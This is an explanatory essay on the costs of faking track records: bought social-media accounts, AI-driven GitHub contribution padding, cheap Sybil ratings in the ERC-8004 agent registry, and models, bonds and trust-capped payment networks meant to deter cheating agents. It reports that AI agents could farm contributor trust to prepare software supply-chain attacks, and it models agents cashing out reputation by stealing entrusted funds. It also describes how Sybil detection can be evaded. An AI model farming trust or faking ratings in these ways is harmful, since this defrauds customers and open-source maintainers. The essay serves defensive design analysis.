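People buy and sell social media accounts on open marketplaces. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on one of them, Fameswap, with a total asking price of $366.7 million. An earlier study found 3,112 listings there between 2019 and 2021. Asking prices exaggerate the size of the trade, since 16 sellers wanted more than $1 million each. The researchers found sale amounts for only 1,590 transactions, which totaled $1.16 million, an average of about $730. Many other sales happen privately or on forums and messaging apps.

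The important figure for a newcomer penalty is the price difference between an old account and a new one, because that is the most an offender would have to pay to avoid the penalty. Public listings don't isolate this difference, because sellers also charge for followers and subject matter, and *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found that old profiles were a minority of those on sale.

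Suppose a marketplace's limits on new accounts cost each newcomer $40 in delayed payments and lost sales, and an aged account costs $10 more than a fresh one. Honest newcomers lose the $40, while offenders can avoid the limits by paying the extra $10. If the marketplace doubles the $40 penalty, more offenders will want aged accounts and their price may rise for a while. But sellers can open accounts in bulk and wait, so the price should fall back towards the small cost of keeping them.

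### Contribution records that AI can build

Open-source programmers also build up public records. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, displays each user's contributions. Recruiters use these to screen candidates, as Neil (2026) notes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*. Neil, who maintains open-source projects, has seen a sharp rise in pull requests (proposed code changes) over the past year. He suspects that many contributors ask an AI model to pick projects, find faults and submit fixes, mainly to improve their profiles.

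One recent contributor to Neil's projects had done almost nothing on GitHub between late 2018 and a few weeks before. A rule based on account age would still treat that person as long established. A programmer who came back to the hobby with an AI tool would leave the same gap, so it doesn't prove bad intent.

People were padding their GitHub track records before AI agents could do it for them. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024), a security alert circulated in June 2024, described accounts that commented on or approved discussions and code changes that projects had already closed. The accounts could do this for free, without contributing anything to the projects.

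AI agents can farm a track record with real work instead. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), a developer named Nolan Lawson received an email in February 2026 from an agent calling itself Kai Gritun. It offered to help with a database he maintains and cited more than six accepted changes to another project. The agent was open about being an AI, and its code may have been good. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that agents submitting huge numbers of changes could help set up attacks on important software. A long list of accepted changes used to take too much skilled work to be an easy way to prepare a single attack, but an agent can now build one with little human effort. Even honest work is weak evidence of what the agent's principal will do with the trust it earns.

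An attacker took this route without AI against xz, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. After about two years of useful contributions, the attacker had the authority to publish new versions, and in 2024 released one with a hidden backdoor. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious releases in both the xz case and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through shared code packages in 2025, came from already trusted accounts.

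Projects have mostly responded to AI-written code by restricting outsiders. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) lists Rust, Godot and curl among the projects with tighter rules, and GitHub now lets maintainers limit who can open a pull request. Chiang argues that these limits reduce the volume of poor submissions but don't solve the trust problem, because projects lack reviewers and careful control of permissions. Two attacks are too few to show whether veterans are more dangerous than newcomers, especially as attacks that reviewers reject rarely make the news, but they are a good reason to review trusted contributors' releases too.

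### What a good rating costs

Under ERC-8004, the standard for listing AI agents on blockchains, an agent can get a good record without doing any work. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
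| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all the agents, and 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share one stock description of a trading agent. In a separate count for Ethereum up to 9 June, OB-David found that about 95% of agents had no recorded client (*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*). A commenter on the post objected that agents may deal with one another off the blockchain, which the count would miss. Some of these agents may therefore be in use, but a customer who consults the registry can't see those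 dealings either.

The registry's only built-in defence is a ban on owners rating their own agents, which an owner can get around by opening another wallet. The registry summarises ratings as a plain average and accepts enormous numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help less than one might expect. To lift an agent with n ratings and an average of m above a threshold t, an attacker needs this many ratings of 100:

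k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more top ratings to raise its average to 90, which costs about a cent on Base. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 needs 1,000 more, which costs $2.70. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each of the three blockchains needed only one top rating to reach 90. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of that rating.

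At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Requiring proof of payment would not be enough, because reviewers can already attach it and the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a claimed payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without one. Even if the registry confirmed payments, an owner could pay their own agent from a second wallet and get nearly all the money back. Anduin's ratings avoid this problem because they ignore buyers outside the customer's own circle.

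### How the study identified Sybils, and how it could err

A new blockchain wallet usually needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it the first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source, counting the same address on different blockchains as one party. They excluded wallets whose first funder was a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), because many unrelated people may use the same program.

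This test could flag honest strangers. Two people who withdraw currency from the same exchange may be flagged because they share a first funder, unless the analyst recognises and excludes the exchange's wallets. A platform that sets up agents for its customers could cause the same error if it also paid for their first transactions. An account associated with one platform that sets up agents, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses.

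The test can also miss Sybils if an attacker funds each wallet from a different source or uses a smart contract as the funder. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 contract-funded wallets, which the main test had left out, to a single operator. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards.

Reviewers can be coordinated without being dishonest. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total, and their most common score was 70. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by about nine points, so the flagged reviewers weren't generally inflating scores. An automated rating service that spread its work over several wallets would produce a similar pattern. On Ethereum, the pattern looks more like deliberate promotion. Among agents with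 a valid file and a service, 81% had ratings from flagged reviewers. Removing those ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points where other ratings remained.

The exact shares of Sybils are therefore uncertain, and Xiong and colleagues have no confirmed cases to measure the test's error rate against. Whatever the shares are, there is still reason not to trust these scores, because ratings cost cents or less and almost none can be tied to a real job.

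### When cashing out pays

Even an honestly earned record may be a poor guide to what an agent does next. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as a kind of capital with two parts. Its level is how good the agent's ratings are, and its maturity is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine the agent's volume, the value of the business that customers entrust to it. In the paper's numerical example, volume is the square root of level times maturity, with a maximum of 1.

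In each period the agent either works honestly and earns a fee on its volume, or takes a share of the money entrusted to it and starts again as a newcomer. Honest work also involves choosing how much to spend on quality. If reputation changes very slowly, the agent's best course is simple to work out, because its volume stays about the same from one period to the next. Honesty pays as long as:

f × v / (1 − β) ≥ θ × v − R + β × f × v₀ / (1 − β)

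The left side is the value to the agent of earning the fee f on volume v forever, where the discount factor β is the weight it gives to income one period later. The right side is the value of taking a share θ of its volume, paying R to re-enter the market, and then working honestly with a newcomer's volume v₀. If R is so low that the agent would cheat again immediately, the right side is even larger.

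Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70%, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a newcomer's volume of 0.01. With β at 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6v and cheating about 0.7v − 0.045, where v is the agent's volume, so cheating pays more once the volume passes about 0.45. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 has a volume of 0.3 and earns more by staying honest. If its maturity grows to 0.7 while its ratings stay the same, its volume reaches 0.79 and it earns more by cheating, so in this case the longer record makes the agent more dangerous.

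When β is 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2 × v, and no agent in the example gains by cheating. In general, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when θ exceeds f / (1 − β), the value of earning fees forever on each unit of volume. An agent with frequent customers has less reason to cheat because its next fees arrive sooner.

The same formula shows how large an effect a newcomer penalty can have. In the table, β stays at 0.9 and only the volume a newcomer gets varies.

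| Newcomer's volume, as a share of the maximum | Cheating pays for agents whose volume is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% of the maximum |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | Any level |

Generous treatment of newcomers removes the incentive to be honest, as Friedman and Resnick's theorem on paying dues suggests. But refusing newcomers all business is barely better than giving them 1% of the maximum volume, and it leaves the most trusted agents tempted to cheat. Raising the re-entry cost from 0.05 to 0.11 would keep them all honest. Fake records weaken the incentive to be honest. If an offender can buy enough ratings for a few dollars to start at 10% of the maximum volume, the last row of the table applies, however the marketplace treats true newcomers.

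Gatta and colleagues chose the model's values for illustration and leave fitting it to data from real agent markets to later work. The formula is least reliable for newcomers because it ignores the reputation they could build by working honestly. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the results nearly matched the formula when reputation changed very slowly, but the gap grew as reputation changed faster. The model also assumes that an agent loses its reputation whenever it cheats. If the agent could keep part of its record after cheating, it would generally be tempted to cheat in more situations, which is a reason to remove an offender's whole history rather than only lower its score.

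### What a bond adds, and what it costs

Gatta and colleagues then add a bond that grows with the agent's volume. Suppose the bond is 10% of volume, and the agent could have earned 3% per period on that money elsewhere. With β at 0.9, cheating at the maximum volume is now worth about 0.56 and honest work 0.57, so honest work is the better choice at every level. The bond costs the honest agent 0.3% of its volume each period, or one-twentieth of its 6% fee.

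In the model, raising the bond can also lead honest agents to spend less on quality, and never leads them to spend more, because extra business brings in less profit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it to reduce the burden. They don't analyse bonds so costly that honest work would lose money, but expect that these could make cheating more common.

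A proportional bond treats new agents better than a flat deposit does. An agent with 1% of the largest agent's volume posts a bond 1% as large, so the bond is largest where there is most to steal. The bond protects customers only if the volume figure is accurate.

### Limiting losses instead of scoring trust

A payment system can also limit how much a stranger can take instead of estimating how trustworthy the stranger is. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does this with a network in which each link records how much money one agent will risk on another. Suppose agent E wants to pay agent C $5 but has never dealt with it. If E trusts B with at least $5, and B trusts C with at least $5, the payment goes through and the system reserves $5 on both links.

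E then reports on the result. After a good report, the system frees the reserved amounts and adds a direct link worth $5 from E to C. A neutral report, or no report before the deadline, frees the amounts without adding a link. A bad report permanently removes the $5 from both links.

Fake identities gain nothing from giving one another good ratings in this system. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to an offender's agents, the offender can take at most $20 at that moment, whether it runs five identities or 10,000. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the possible loss stayed at the limit. When they instead let the permitted payment grow with the number of good ratings, the possible loss was 10,000 times as large.

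Offenders could also pose as buyers and give honest sellers bad reports to destroy trust within the network. But they first have to pay honest agents to gain a link into it, and a limit on the length of each route caps the damage. If routes can have at most six links, each dollar an offender has paid can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents.

A new provider can buy its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. That trust comes from a limited budget that the system's designated honest agents set aside. An offender who pays $50 for $50 of trust can at best break even by stealing immediately. If it first completes an honest $50 job and gets a good report, it gains another $50 of trust from that customer, so it could take $100 after paying $50. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit covers the risk at one moment, not the total loss over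 time. If buyers notice a fraud only after the deadline for reports, the system restores the trust and the offender can steal again.

The limit also blocks honest trade when the network is sparse. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions. For 44% of attempted payments, no set of routes had enough trust between buyer and seller. Even under their loosest rules, only half of the payments went through, while all of them did under the same rules in a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents. A new agent with few links in a young market would therefore face something close to a newcomer penalty. Approving each common payment on Ethereum also costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is a lot for a purchase of less than a dollar.

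### When the penalty only taxes honest newcomers

In the *Trustless Agents Plus* example, an agent on a single blockchain needs about 380 perfect ratings to pass the 7,000-point threshold. An offender can fake these ratings for about $1 at the median cost on Base, so the threshold barely slows them. An honest developer has to find hundreds of customers willing to leave a rating, which may keep their agent out for months.

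A newcomer penalty deters cheating only if cheaters have to go through it again. The operator must therefore link the misconduct to the identity, and replacing the record must cost more than the penalty it avoids. Legal identity checks, a bond for each agent and ratings from customers the buyer already trusts all make a record more expensive to replace. A longer waiting period does little if offenders can buy accounts that have already completed it.

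Operators can test whether a track record is trustworthy by estimating what it would cost to fake one on their own system. If an aged account or a batch of ratings costs less than a newly trusted agent could steal, the record offers no protection, and a harsher penalty for newcomers won't fix that. The operator would do better to limit how much any account, old or new, can take until there is evidence that is harder to fake. In an ERC-8004 marketplace, that would mean treating an agent with 50 unverified ratings much like an agent with none, since 50 ratings cost about 14 cents on Base.
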